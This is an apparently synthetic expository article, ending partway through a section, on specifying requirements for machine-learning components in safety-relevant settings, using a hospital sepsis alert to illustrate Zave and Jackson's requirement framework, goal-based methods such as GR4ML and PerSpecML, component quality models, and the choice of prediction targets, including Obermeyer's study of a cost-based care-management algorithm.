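# Specifying Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Safety-Relevant Domains

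## What does it mean to state a requirement for a component that learns?

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering in which engineers work out what a system has to achieve, write it down and check that the written statement fits what people need. Machine learning (ML) methods derive a program's behaviour from examples instead of from written instructions. Both apply when a trained model is part of a system whose failure can injure someone, such as a hospital tool that warns nurses of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a camera system that detects pedestrians or software that looks for cancer in scans. Engineers of conventional safety-relevant software write rules and check the code against them. Nobody writes the rules inside a trained model, but the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator still need a statement of what the model has to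 do and how well.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The vocabulary for stating requirements predates the current wave of machine learning. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that they began by applying formal methods to requirements, but felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some very basic issues. Their framework separates the machine, the computer system that a project will build, from the environment. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary drawn from the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world that matters to the project.

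A requirement is a condition that stakeholders want to hold in the environment once the system is in use. A specification states what the machine itself must do. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, treats it as a restricted form of requirement, one that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A domain assumption is a statement about the environment that people take to be true whatever the machine does. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between the three as

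D, S ⊨ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification, R for the requirements, and the sign ⊨ for "guarantee" in the logical sense. If the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds too.

The requirement for a hospital sepsis alert is that patients who develop sepsis receive treatment earlier than they do now. Software cannot achieve this alone, because hospital staff give the treatment. The specification, S, therefore covers only the software's inputs and outputs. For example, it might require the software to compute a risk score every fifteen minutes from the vital signs and laboratory results in the patient's record, and to page the responsible nurse when the score crosses a threshold. D contains the assumptions that link S to the requirement: clinicians order blood tests promptly, the laboratory returns the results in time to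 act, nurses read the alerts, and a doctor is free to respond. If the results arrive six hours late, the software can satisfy S without any patient being treated earlier.

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around trained models, adds a second relation, that the implementation must satisfy the specification. A failure can then come from a wrong requirement, a false assumption, a specification that is mistaken or too weak to secure the requirement, or faulty code. Engineers focus mostly on faulty code, for which they have plenty of testing tools, but to Kästner, false assumptions seem the more pressing problem in almost every discussion of safety.

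The example of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993, involves no machine learning. The aircraft's software had to keep the thrust reversers from engaging in the air. Since software cannot detect directly whether a plane is flying, the specification relied on sensors. It blocked the reversers unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. On the day of the crash, the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so neither condition held for several seconds after the plane had landed. The requirement was sound and the code matched the specification, but the assumption that connected the sensor readings to the state of the aircraft was wrong.

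### What training puts in place of a written rule

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines an ML component as a data pipeline that turns incoming data into model inputs, a trained model that computes an output from them, and optionally a post-processing step that puts this output into the form the next component needs. In the sepsis alert, the pipeline collects heart rate, temperature and blood values, converts units and fills gaps; the model returns a number between 0 and 1; and the post-processing compares that number with the threshold. A unit error in the pipeline can ruin the alert as thoroughly as a poor model can. The ML-enabled system is the whole system in which the component works, including the ordinary software and the nurses. Many of the component's requirements come from this larger system. If the alert shares a server with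 other hospital software, for instance, the component must work within limits on memory and response time.

Most industrial applications use supervised learning. Developers collect past cases and label each one with the answer the model should give. For a hospital stay, the label might record whether the patient developed sepsis and when. A training algorithm starts with a function that has many adjustable numbers, then repeatedly compares the function's outputs with the labels and changes the numbers to reduce the disagreement. The developers keep some cases out of training, called held-out data, and score the finished model on them.

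This procedure differs from writing code in three ways that matter for requirements. First, no one writes the rule. Developers choose the data, the labels and the quantity that training minimises, and training produces the rule. Kästner points out that people use machine learning because they do not know how to specify the function they want. They can write "report whether this scan shows cancer", but they cannot list the conditions under which the answer is right, and such a list may be impossible for some concepts.

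A requirement for a learned component also has to allow some rate of error. A function that computes the next calendar date has a bug if it gets a single date wrong, whereas a cancer model that misreads one scan in a test set may still be very good. But errors can be concentrated in one group. Kästner imagines an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time and consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. The requirement therefore needs to specify whom the errors may affect as well as how often they may occur.

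Finally, behaviour depends on data. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats behaviour as a function of a whole configuration: code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the input variables, the trained weights, any prompts, and the computing environment. Retraining the sepsis model on another hospital's records gives a different alert from the same code. The model's performance can also decline with no visible cause when the environment changes, even if every file stays the same. Bennaceur and colleagues describe how this dependence on data complicates the relation D, S ⊨ R, since S comes from data instead of from an author and D often stays implicit. Suppose doctors in the training records ordered a certain blood test only when they already suspected sepsis. The model may rely on that habit even though nobody listed it as an assumption.

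Conventional software also rarely has a complete formal specification, as Kästner concedes, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. But when the specification for conventional software is vague, engineers can still ask the programmer what rule the code follows.

### The measures

A specification for a learned component has to state how often the component may be wrong, so a reader needs to know three measures. Sensitivity, which machine-learning texts call recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that are correct.

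Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a ward develop sepsis, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. It flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without, so the positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, about 30 percent. If the same model has the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where only 10 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, nurses there get 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops below 8 percent.

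Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, doesn't show which kinds of errors a program makes. In Kästner's screening example, where one person in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time but misses everyone who has the disease.

Many models return a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alert. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The curve is usually the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers like this measure because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold. Kästner finds it less useful in practice for the same reason, because some ranges of sensitivity or precision are unacceptable.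 Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 20 percent risk of sepsis, about 20 percent should turn out to have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores.

### How the field arose

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), an early and much-cited paper on the subject, is based on interviews of about an hour each with four data scientists. Two worked in research, one worked in the car industry, and one worked in finance. The data scientist from the car industry regarded predictive power as a functional requirement, a statement of what the system does, and complained that customers do not understand the measures of it. He preferred to report "lift", the improvement over random choice. If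 women between 20 and 40 make up 15 percent of a population and 60 percent of the people a model selects, the lift is 4, which sounds better to a client than 60 percent.

Vogelsang and Borg concluded from the interviews that requirements engineers must learn these measures, and must also specify which decisions need an explanation, which personal characteristics the model may not use to discriminate, and what the data must be like. But the practitioner who insisted on a clear metric thought requirements on data were futile: "You could try, but it won't help". Four interviews are too few to show how common any view is, and Vogelsang and Borg left safety-critical systems to later work.

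*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey of practitioners, found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work. Requirements are most often documented in interactive notebooks, which mix code, results and comments. Respondents' main difficulties were managing customers' expectations and aligning requirements with the available data. A notebook is a reasonable record of what a data scientist tried, but a poor basis for holding a supplier to a requirement.

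*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the mapping studies, which chart a research field by classifying its publications. Its search covered work from 2010 onwards but found nothing relevant before 2017. It found two papers from 2017, 13 from 2019 and 35 from 2022, and 126 in total up to July 2023. Three earlier reviews, which covered work up to 2020 or 2021, each found between 27 and 35 studies.

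The number of papers has grown faster than the evidence for what they propose. Of the 126 papers, 74 propose a solution. Twenty of these also validate it and 22 evaluate it in practice, which leaves at least 32 that do neither. Among the 77 papers that deal with writing specifications, 30 introduce a new practice and only three apply an existing one, so the field has produced many methods and few comparisons between them. Specification is still one of the most frequently reported challenges in the literature. In 2026, Alenezi still describes ML-specific proposals as weakly evaluated, though he relies on a mapping study that covers papers only through the end of 2020.

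Practice seems to lag as well. In 2025, Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test. Accuracy made up about 19 percent of the 128 answers, and the next most frequent properties, including latency and bias, made up about 6 percent each. The sample was small and recruited by invitation, but the result agrees with the older complaints. The newest work concerns software agents, which use a language model and external tools to act for a user. In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people who develop such agents and found that teams build an agent, watch what it does, and then revise its requirements, rather than fixing them in advance.

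### Is the trained model an implementation or a specification?

The proposals rest on different views of where a trained model belongs in Zave and Jackson's scheme, and the choice affects what a test can show.

On the more familiar reading, the model is an implementation. Someone states S, developers train a model, and testers check the model against S. Alenezi makes this precise with an "evaluation-led specification", which consists of an evaluation dataset, a set of measures and a threshold for each. A configuration meets the specification if it passes every threshold on that dataset. Because tests use finite samples, he also requires the probability of accepting a configuration that does not meet the specification to stay below a chosen level δ. For the sepsis alert, a hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 80 percent and a positive predictive value of at least 25 percent, with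 δ at 5 percent. Testing is then verification, the check of a product against a written statement, and it ends in a pass or a fail.

Kästner thinks this gives the model the wrong role. He argues that software can be correct only relative to a specification, and that no document specifies the right output for each input to a learned model; the labelled examples are at best a partial specification. Training infers a general rule from observations, as requirements engineers do when they infer a specification from interviews, whereas coding starts from an existing specification. He therefore treats the learned model as a specification derived from data, and the mostly generated code that runs it as the implementation. The idea goes back to a 2020 essay, *Machine learning is requirements engineering*. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which presents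 a method for specifying such systems from several stakeholders' perspectives, cites that essay.

If Kästner is right, testing a model is validation, a check on whether the model fits the need, and no test can show that the model is correct. Testers would ask whether the training data were representative and sufficient, much as one asks whether an analyst consulted all the relevant stakeholders. They would score the model separately for different groups of patients and look for shortcuts. Kästner reports that some cancer-detection models relied on the scanner's identification number, because mobile scanners serve the sickest patients. For a high-risk use, testers would want a clinical trial of the entire system. Kästner acknowledges that the analogy between a model and a specification is weak in one respect, since stakeholders can read a written specification and object to it, but hardly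 anyone can read the weights of a neural network.

He also anticipates the reply that a specification may be probabilistic. Most trained models give the same output every time for the same input, so repeating a run does not bring the output closer to the right answer. The problem is that the right answers have not been specified, and statistics cannot supply that specification.

"Flag at least 80 percent of the patients who go on to develop sepsis" is a perfectly good specification, and testers can find a model in breach of it, but it doesn't determine which patients the model should flag. Two models can both pass and flag different people, a problem known as underspecification. For the individual patient, the only rule is the model itself, so Kästner's description fits better there. The threshold reading also relies heavily on D. A pass on the evaluation data supports a claim about the ward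 only if the ward's patients resemble those in the data and the labels mark sepsis correctly. A team that treats the model as an implementation has to write these conditions down as domain assumptions, and a team that treats it as a specification has to investigate them during validation. A safety-relevant project probably needs to do both.

Bennaceur and colleagues keep the relation D, S ⊨ R and use failures to revise all three of its terms. In a driving simulator, they varied pedestrians, clothing and weather to find conditions within the assumed domain in which an automated braking system violated its safety requirement. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Engineers can respond by changing the data, the model or the controller, by restating the requirement, or by narrowing the conditions their claims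 cover. Failures in extreme fog, for example, showed that the stated assumptions had not defined the limits of the domain clearly enough. The search covers only the factors that someone thought to include, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure.

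## How do perspective-based methods lead from a clinical goal to a model and its data?

Zave and Jackson's relation links requirements, specifications and domain assumptions, but gives no procedure for finding them. A hospital that wants fewer deaths from sepsis still has to work out which decision a model could improve, what the model should report and which records it should learn from. No single person knows all of this. Clinicians know the decisions, data scientists know the algorithms, and database staff know what the records contain. Perspective-based methods give each group its own part of a shared description and then connect the parts.

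GR4ML, a framework from the University of Toronto, makes these connections most explicit. It uses goal-oriented requirements engineering, in which analysts start from what stakeholders want to achieve and break it down in diagrams until they reach something measurable. In *Using Conceptual Modeling to Drive Machine Learning Solutions Development*, Nalchigar and Yu say they knew of no other systematic framework that covered every stage from goals to data preparation. Theirs has three linked diagrams, called views. According to the University of Toronto's account, business analysts mainly build the business view, data scientists the analytics design view, and database administrators and data engineers the data preparation view, though the roles overlap in practice.

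### The business view: from a goal to a question

According to the University of Toronto's *gr4ml introduction*, analysts use the business view to establish who needs the system, for what and why. An actor is a person or role, such as a ward nurse. A strategic goal is something the organisation wants to achieve, and an indicator is a number that measures progress towards it. A decision goal marks a point where an actor has to choose between options. A question goal is something the actor needs to know to make that choice, and an insight is the kind of finding that would answer the question, such as the output of a predictive model.

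The framework comes with prompting questions for each of these elements. Suppose analysts apply them to the sepsis alert, with the strategic goal of reducing deaths from sepsis on the wards. The University of Toronto's *gr4ml guidelines* offer three questions to ask about a goal. "Why are we doing this?" leads to broader goals, such as lowering the hospital's overall mortality. "How are we achieving this?" leads to narrower ones, such as starting antibiotics sooner. "How else can we achieve this?" brings out alternatives, which might include preventing infections from catheters or speeding up the laboratory, neither of which needs a trained model. A hospital that asks this last question early may find that its laboratory is the bottleneck before it pays for an alert. As an indicator, the analysts could choose the median time from the first signs of sepsis to the first dose of antibiotics.

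Further prompts cover which decisions need support from data, who makes them, which goal each one serves and how often it comes up. On the ward, the nurse decides at each round of observations whether to call a doctor. Analysts who have a diagram of the ward's procedures can look for such decisions just before a procedure branches. The guidelines allow them to link only from a strategic goal to a decision, so they cannot add a decision first and find a purpose for it afterwards.

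To decide whether to call a doctor, the nurse needs to know who will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Analysts record four attributes of this question. Its type is the question word, "who". Its topic is the patients' vital signs and laboratory results, which identifies the relevant hospital data. Its tense is the future, and its frequency is every fifteen minutes. The tense narrows the choice of technique. A summary of the records can show who developed sepsis last month, but this question calls for a prediction.

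The insight that answers the question is therefore a predictive model, and analysts give it attributes as well. The input is the vital signs and laboratory results, and the output is a risk score. The usage frequency is every fifteen minutes, the update frequency might be once a year, and the learning period might be the last three years of admissions. By defining the input, output and frequencies, the analysts have started to write the specification, S. The strategic goal and its indicator belong to the requirement, R, because they concern patients and treatment. Whether six hours is the right horizon and what counts as sepsis are still undecided, and these choices determine what the model will learn.

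Under the guidelines, every question at the lowest level of the diagram needs at least one insight. If the analysts cannot find one, they may need to break the question down further, or the hospital may lack the data. For instance, a nurse might want to know which patients had taken antibiotics before admission, but the hospital's database may not record this. By noticing the gap, the analysts identify a data requirement before anyone has trained a model.

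### The analytics design and data preparation views

Data scientists then use the insight to state an analytics goal in the analytics design view. In the framework, this goal is to predict the value of a variable, describe a dataset, or prescribe the best of several options. The type of insight determines the kind of goal, so the sepsis question becomes a prediction goal. The data scientists then link the goal to algorithms that could achieve it, perhaps logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees. Catalogues of known algorithms help them with this step.

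The choice between the algorithms depends on softgoals, the framework's name for quality requirements such as speed or interpretability. Influence links record how each design choice affects each softgoal. For example, a doctor can read the weights of a small logistic regression but can hardly follow a vote among five hundred trees, even if the trees rank patients better. Because the links record this trade-off, a clinician can see it and object to it.

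The view also contains indicators for the algorithms, with a prompt for analysts to set upper or lower limits on them. The prompt's example is a minimum accuracy, but for a condition as rare as sepsis, the hospital would do better to set limits on sensitivity and positive predictive value. GR4ML doesn't include a method for choosing these limits.

Data engineers build the data preparation view, which shows how raw tables become a table that an algorithm can use. It contains the tables and their relationships, the preparation tasks (cleaning, reduction, transformation and integration), the operators that carry out each task, and the data flows between operators. For the sepsis alert, the raw tables might be admissions, vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions. A filter keeps adult ward patients, a join brings each patient's measurements together, and an aggregation reduces them to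 one row per patient for every fifteen minutes. The prompts cover where the data are stored, their format and level of aggregation, and any concerns about their quality. An engineer who answers them carefully might notice that the laboratory table records when a nurse drew the blood but not when the result came back. A model trained on that table would learn from results hours before they would be available on the ward.

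Two kinds of link join the views. The prepared table "is required for" the analytics goal, and the analytics goal "generates" the insight. The University of Toronto illustrates the chain with a bank. A table of applicant profiles is required for a classification, which generates a model that labels each applicant's credit risk as high or low. A case worker uses the label to answer the question they need to settle before deciding on an application, and that decision is part of processing applications. Staff can trace a change in either direction along such a chain, from new units in the hospital's laboratory up to the nurse's decision, or from a rapid-response team taking over that decision down to the tables.

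The bank example also has a weakness, because the case worker's indicator is average resolution time, which a bank could improve with a model that quickly assigns risk labels at random. Even when the links show that a table serves a goal, the indicator may not measure what matters about that goal.

Teams may build the views from the top down, from the bottom up or by combining the two. Starting from the available data carries a particular risk in medicine. In *User-centred design for machine learning in health care*, Patel, Lopez-martinez and colleagues (2022) describe designing a model around the data instead of a real clinical problem as a common pitfall. Their toolkit's four questions cover, among other things, which problems are solvable, what machine learning would add, and how a prediction would lead to action. A GR4ML diagram contains much of the same information, but a team that starts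 with the data can fill in the goals last to justify a model it already wants to build.

For a safety-relevant system, a bigger gap is that none of the main elements the University of Toronto lists for the three views is meant for domain assumptions. The closest is the situation, an internal or external factor that analysts can take from a survey of the organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Analysts could complete all three views without writing down that nurses must read the alert and a doctor must be free to come. The views also have no element for hazards, which need a separate analysis.

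### The healthcare case study

The main test of GR4ML is a health care case study published in 2021. The researchers wanted to know whether the framework is useful and has enough concepts to express what a real project needs. They worked with a team that already had an analytics product, but deliberately kept the modellers from knowing what it was. After the modelling sessions, they asked the team seven questions, including whether the modellers had ended up describing the existing product, what the framework lacked, and which parts of it were least useful.

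This study is stronger than most in the field because the product was withheld from the modellers. Modellers who know a product can always redraw it in a new notation, which shows only that the notation can express it. Here they had to derive the product from the goals, and Nalchigar and Yu report that they succeeded. However, the participants knew their own product and may have unintentionally steered the sessions towards it.

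The study also found that the framework brought out requirements that the team would otherwise have missed. While the modellers worked on the business view, the idea emerged that government health programmes can fail partly because they enrol the wrong doctors. Published research supports this idea, but neither the modellers nor the project team knew of it at the time. The example shows how questions about goals can widen a project. A team that begins with patient records will probably think of predictions about patients. If it also asks why a programme succeeds or fails, it may see that it needs to know which doctors to enrol, which requires different data and a different model.

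Participants liked starting from business goals and working through decisions and questions to reach the machine-learning requirements. They also thought the diagrams helped people in different roles understand one another. But some of the interview questions encouraged favorable answers. Interviewers asked for two or three examples of missing features that seemed worth adding after the sessions, and such examples are easy to come up with on request. They also asked whether the framework would have led to a viable product more easily or sooner, which nobody can know in retrospect.

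The weaknesses participants reported deserve more attention than the strengths, because participants had less reason to invent them. The framework had no guidelines for setting the scope of the goal diagrams. Each "why" leads to a broader goal, so a team that starts with sepsis can end up at the hospital's mission statement. The framework also gave no support for ranking requirements or modelling their impact, although the University of Toronto lists prioritisation as a purpose of the business view. In a clinical project, the diagrams would include both a missed case of sepsis and a slow screen without showing that the missed case matters far more.

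There is some evidence, from one experienced practitioner, that people other than the framework's inventors can use it. In *Designing Business Analytics Solutions*, Nalchigar and Yu (2020) describe how this practitioner, who had no part in the original development, applied the framework, and they turn the lessons into guidelines for later users.

### Concerns that lie outside the three views

The chain in GR4ML ends when the insight reaches the nurse. GR4ML has no view for how the alert looks on her screen, whether she can dismiss it, or what happens when the server is down. *PerSpecML*, a method from Brazil, is meant to address this kind of omission. It groups 59 concerns into five perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, the paper that presents it, calls GR4ML relevant but argues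 that a specification must also cover infrastructure and user experience, because designers and software engineers need them.

Working with PerSpecML is more like going through a catalogue than deriving one element from another. Under user experience, a hospital team would discuss how to explain the alert and how nurses can report a false alarm. Under infrastructure, it would discuss availability and cost. The model perspective includes a baseline for comparison, fairness and the decline of performance over time. Under data, the team would consider, among other things, whether clinical experts should check a "golden" dataset. A diagram shows how the concerns relate and who should discuss them. The catalogue makes it harder to forget a topic, but a team can address all 59 concerns without asking whether a faster laboratory would save more lives than a model.

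PerSpecML draws on its developers' four years of work in ML projects and on a literature review. They began with 45 concerns, which they discussed with three data scientists, two developers and three project leads. They then tried successive versions in two university courses, with practitioners in a research and development programme, and in two case studies at a large Brazilian e-commerce company. Participants found it more useful and easier to use from one trial to the next. The revisions may explain this, but the participants also changed, from students to professionals, and none of these settings resembles a hospital ward.

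*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method was used in a project at EXA, a Brazilian cybersecurity company that wanted to protect users from online fraud. By then the catalogue had 60 concerns. The team worked in short agile cycles, revising the plan after each. It first used PerSpecML to write a deliberately flexible initial specification. It then split the learned features into "data stories", which describe work on obtaining and processing data, and "model stories", which describe work on training, validation and deployment. While the data scientists experimented, the software developers could build against a stand-in that imitated the model's expected output.

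Each version of the model had to reach a "layer of done", a milestone with its own measures and acceptance criteria. One of these layers is the minimal valuable model, which is not yet optimal but good enough to deploy and bring a measurable benefit. A fraud filter can go into use at this layer and improve later. A sepsis alert would need much stricter criteria for the same layer, because patients depend on the first release as much as on later ones.

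Romao and colleagues gave the development team a questionnaire and interviewed the company's business owner and the project lead. Participants found the approach useful, intended to keep using it, and credited it with better communication and early checks on what was feasible. But the team still had difficulty turning concerns into requirements it could act on, and estimating how long the machine-learning work would take. The first difficulty is serious for a specification method because a concern such as "fairness" is quick to write down, but deciding which groups of patients to compare, and what difference in sensitivity to accept, can take weeks.

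### What testers can check on the component alone

Neither GR4ML nor PerSpecML specifies who can test which requirement. This matters when a hospital buys a model from a contractor, or when the data scientists and software engineers belong to different teams. A contractor can show that a model finds 80 percent of the sepsis cases in a test set, but cannot show that patients receive antibiotics sooner.

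Lewis and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a quality model that deals with this problem. A quality model is a structured list of properties that engineers use to specify and test a product. International standards already provide one for software and another for AI systems, but the one for AI systems mixes properties of the system with properties of the component. Lewis and colleagues took 163 quality attributes from three standards and two published studies, one of them from the travel company Booking.com. They sorted the attributes into 80 groups of near-synonyms and decided where engineers can test each group.

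They distinguish three kinds of attributes. Testers can check 44 groups of attributes on the component itself. Ten groups concern only the whole system. Sixty-five groups belong to the system but impose requirements on the component, and testers can also check 40 of these on the component itself. For example, the developer of a sepsis model cannot test co-existence, the ability to share a computer with other software without harming it, but can test whether the model meets the resulting limits on memory and response time. If the component fails a test, the system's engineers may learn that their demand was unrealistic.

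The boundary is not obvious, even to specialists. When the four researchers first classified the groups separately, their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion. They agreed unanimously that scalability belongs to the system, yet practitioners in their later survey named it among the properties they test, or should test, most often.

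Further sorting left 30 attributes in seven categories. The table pairs one attribute from each category with an invented requirement for the sepsis alert.

| Category and number of attributes | Example | Possible requirement for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis (4) | Monitorability | Record every score and the time taken to compute it |
| Confidence (3) | Explainability | Show the nurse which measurements raised the score |
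| Consistency (2) | Repeatability | Return the same score for the same patient data |
| Continued operation (6) | Robustness | Keep a sensitivity of 80 percent when one temperature reading in ten is missing |
| Maintenance and evolution (7) | Retrainability | Allow the hospital to train a new version on next year's records by the same process |
| Responsible AI (6) | Fairness | Reach a similar sensitivity for women and men |
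| Security and privacy (2) | Resistance | Withstand deliberately falsified inputs |

The list is least convincing on safety. One attribute under responsible AI is "health and safety risk consideration", which Lewis and colleagues define as the component's ability to mitigate risks that its results pose to the health and safety of system users. This definition omits patients, who are the people at risk when nurses use a sepsis alert. It is also doubtful that anyone can test this attribute on a component, because a missed case harms a patient only if nobody else notices the illness in time, and that depends on staffing, routines and other equipment. By the researchers' own distinction, safety looks more like a system property that imposes requirements on the component, such as a minimum sensitivity for the sickest patients.

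Lewis and colleagues built the quality model into MLTE, an open-source process and tool for testing ML components. A developer uses the quality model's attributes to guide requirements negotiations with the people responsible for the system, then looks up the same attributes in a catalogue of reusable test code, which has at least one example for each. PerSpecML's developers regard an earlier version of MLTE as a complement to their method, because PerSpecML helps a team identify its concerns and MLTE helps the team measure them. The attributes do not include data quality, because Lewis and colleagues think it needs its own quality model, so a team that relied on MLTE alone would have no counterpart to GR4ML's data preparation view.

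More than half of the 22 practitioners surveyed were unfamiliar with quality attributes or had only read about them, which shows how much guidance such teams need. Respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important of the 30 attributes. Domain adaptability, the ability to use a component in a related but different setting, was among the lowest rated, although a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere depends on it. Opinions were mixed on fairness and on health and safety risk. Perhaps few respondents worked on products that can injure people, or perhaps they expected someone else to handle safety.

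### Do the methods help?

Studies of both GR4ML and PerSpecML report that teams find requirements they would have missed and that people from different professions understand each other better. These benefits are plausible, but almost all of the evidence comes from the people who invented the methods. Nalchigar and Yu evaluated their own framework, GR4ML, and Marcos Kalinowski, one of PerSpecML's developers, was among the researchers who applied it at EXA. All 22 practitioners in the Software Engineering Institute's survey agreed that considering quality attributes leads to earlier detection of more problems, but they were responding to a statement that already contained that conclusion. The Institute has not yet done a user study of the quality model within MLTE.

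*Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) follows the same pattern in another health project. It applies a framework for human-centred requirements to a mobile app that encourages people with type 2 diabetes to sit less. The researchers had developed both the framework and its supporting tool, and the participants were a software engineer, a project manager and a data scientist from the app's team. A study with three participants can show whether the method is workable, but not how well it would work for others.

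The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem than the number of participants. If a hospital has nurses, data scientists and database engineers meet for several afternoons, they will probably find missing requirements whatever diagrams they draw. None of these studies had a second team with the same goal and the same number of hours, working from a plain checklist or from nothing, so researchers can't credit the method for the requirements found.

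*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, a Delft master's thesis by J.M. Rosenberg (2025), provides some independent evidence. Rosenberg interviewed experts and ran a survey on two ways of making requirements understandable. One was behaviour-driven development, in which teams describe what a system should do in plain sentences that a computer can also run as tests. The other was goal diagrams, drawn both in GR4ML and in i*, an older language for modelling actors and their goals. The examples were loan approval and the COMPAS data, which concern predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. Rosenberg found that short, clear requirements and a diagram of them improved explainability for people with knowledge of machine learning. However, the business view is largely for people without that knowledge, such as nurses, who need to be able to read the diagram to correct it.

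None of these evaluations measured whether a component built with the method performed better in use or whether fewer people came to harm. For a hospital, the evidence is still good enough to justify spending a few afternoons on the prompting questions, since a single missed requirement can have serious consequences. It is too weak to support a claim that the resulting specification is complete. A manufacturer that has worked through all 60 concerns can truthfully say that it considered them, but a regulator could not conclude from this that there are no others.

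## How should the prediction target and the alert threshold be chosen?

Analysts using GR4ML's business view arrive at a question such as "who will develop sepsis in the next six hours?" To train a model to answer it, data scientists need a prediction target, which is a column in a table that holds the answer for each past patient. The hospital also needs an alert threshold, which is the score above which the software pages a nurse. The choice of target and threshold determines which patients get attention.

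### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from US care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that produces these scores. They had access to its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and data on the patients' later health, which is unusual for outside researchers.

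The main sample consisted of primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

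The label was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and the algorithm predicted it well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' illness because they cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Earlier research attributes this gap to barriers to access and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

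To estimate the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase shows the size of the gap, but no retrained model achieved it. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models the same way on different labels and examined the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients.

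| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the new model found fewer of the most expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on the requirement. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label for the manufacturer to choose, since the programme exists partly to save money and the whole industry used the same label. But they point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing acute deterioration and do not reduce every kind of cost.

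Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, against 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. That result comes from past data, and the researchers hoped to put the change into use but had not yet done so.

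In Zave and Jackson's terms, the algorithm met its specification, S, but the domain assumptions, D, included a false one, that spending tracks need equally well in every group. No test against the cost label could have exposed this. The better labels also rest on assumptions. A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor, and using any of the three labels assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, which the study did not test.

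### Proxy labels since 2019

A proxy is a label that stands in for what the organisation really wants to know. Drawing on work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that predicting the wrong target is far more common than predicting the right one poorly for some groups. Emergency departments triage patients partly by the resources each patient will probably use, although the goal is to find urgent conditions. Models of disease onset learn from billing codes, which depend on the doctor, the insurer and the hospital's billing practice, and a sepsis model trained on these codes would have the same problem.

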